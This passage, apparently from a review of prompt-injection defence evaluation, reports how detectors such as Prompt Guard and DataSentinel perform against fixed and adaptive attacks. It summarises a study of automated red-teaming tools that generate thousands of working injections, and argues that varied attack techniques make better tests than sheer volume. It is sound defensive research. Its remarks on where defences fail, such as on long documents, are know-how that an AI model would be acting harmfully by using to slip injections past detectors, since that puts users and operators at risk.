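No defence both kept the model fully useful and stopped the adaptive attack. Attention Tracker stopped nearly everything, but mostly by rejecting harmless text as well. PISanitizer would look excellent in a test that used only the fixed attack.

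Results also varied with document length, which the averages don't show. On short question-answering passages, Prompt Guard reduced the fixed attack's success from 97% to zero. On long government reports, the reduction was only from 89% to 83%, and Prompt Guard had no effect on the plain attack. Either truncation or dilution could explain this. A coverage figure could help distinguish them, but an attack success rate can't. On the long reports, DataSentinel held the fixed attack's success to 3%, but the model's usefulness when there was no attack fell from 24% to 6%.

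Geng and colleagues insert each injection into a document in one piece, so their results don't cover split instructions or very short fields. Their platform could still help an operator test skipping rules. Its defence module returns the model's final response, so the operator could test a whole pipeline with each rule on and off, and add documents from the operator's own system.

### Why variety counts for more than volume

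A test with thousands of attacks may contain only a few different ones. In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in collections made by red-teaming tools, which attack a model automatically so that its developer can fix its weaknesses. They ran two such tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against Qwen3-4B on 560 tasks. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282.

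The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train one copy of the model on each collection, and tested both copies with three new attacks. The most successful attack worked in 47.5% of cases against the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection, and in 27.5% against the other. Training on the larger collection also produced the weaker defence in two of three further comparisons, which used another model or training method.

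To find out why, He and colleagues had a language model describe the technique behind each injection, then scored from 0 to 1 how well the techniques in a collection accounted for a separate set of attacks. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B, and PISmith's stopped improving early in the run. Both tools have features meant to encourage variety, but these measure differences in wording, so rephrasing the same trick can satisfy them.

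Limited evidence suggests that repetition caused the weaker defences. Each test had only 40 cases. The main result is 19 successful attacks against 11, and the other three comparisons differ by only one or two cases. Zorz (2026) reports in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands* that the researchers chose those 40 because simple attacks had already worked on them, which makes the test harder than normal use. A third collection, built with a reward for new techniques, gave the strongest defence in all four comparisons, but it was also the largest of the three, so its size may have helped as well as its variety.

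The study is about training a model, but repetition is a problem for testing a detector too. If a detector tends to catch or miss all the rewordings of a technique together, each extra copy adds little information. Suppose a test has *n* injections, with *m* versions of each technique, and ρ is the correlation between results for versions of the same technique. The test is then about as informative as

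*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent injections. With 1,000 injections, 50 versions of each technique and a correlation of 0.2, that is about 93. The margin of error on a recall of 95% grows from about 1.4 percentage points to 4.4. If the versions always succeed or fail together, the 1,000 injections are worth only 20.

Repeated formatting can also make test results misleading. In the test set that Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş audited, 65.6% of the items were texts placed inside one of five fixed wrappers, and the wrapper alone was enough to identify whether an item was an attack. Adding the wrapper to the same texts raised detection from 86.0% to 98.0% and lowered false positives from 21.2% to 3.2%.

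A detector with skipping rules also needs to be tested on injections that vary in length and location. Twenty techniques, four length bands and three kinds of source make 240 combinations. Even a few examples of each combination would test the rules better than 7,132 injections that are all long enough to pass the gate and short enough to fit the size limit.
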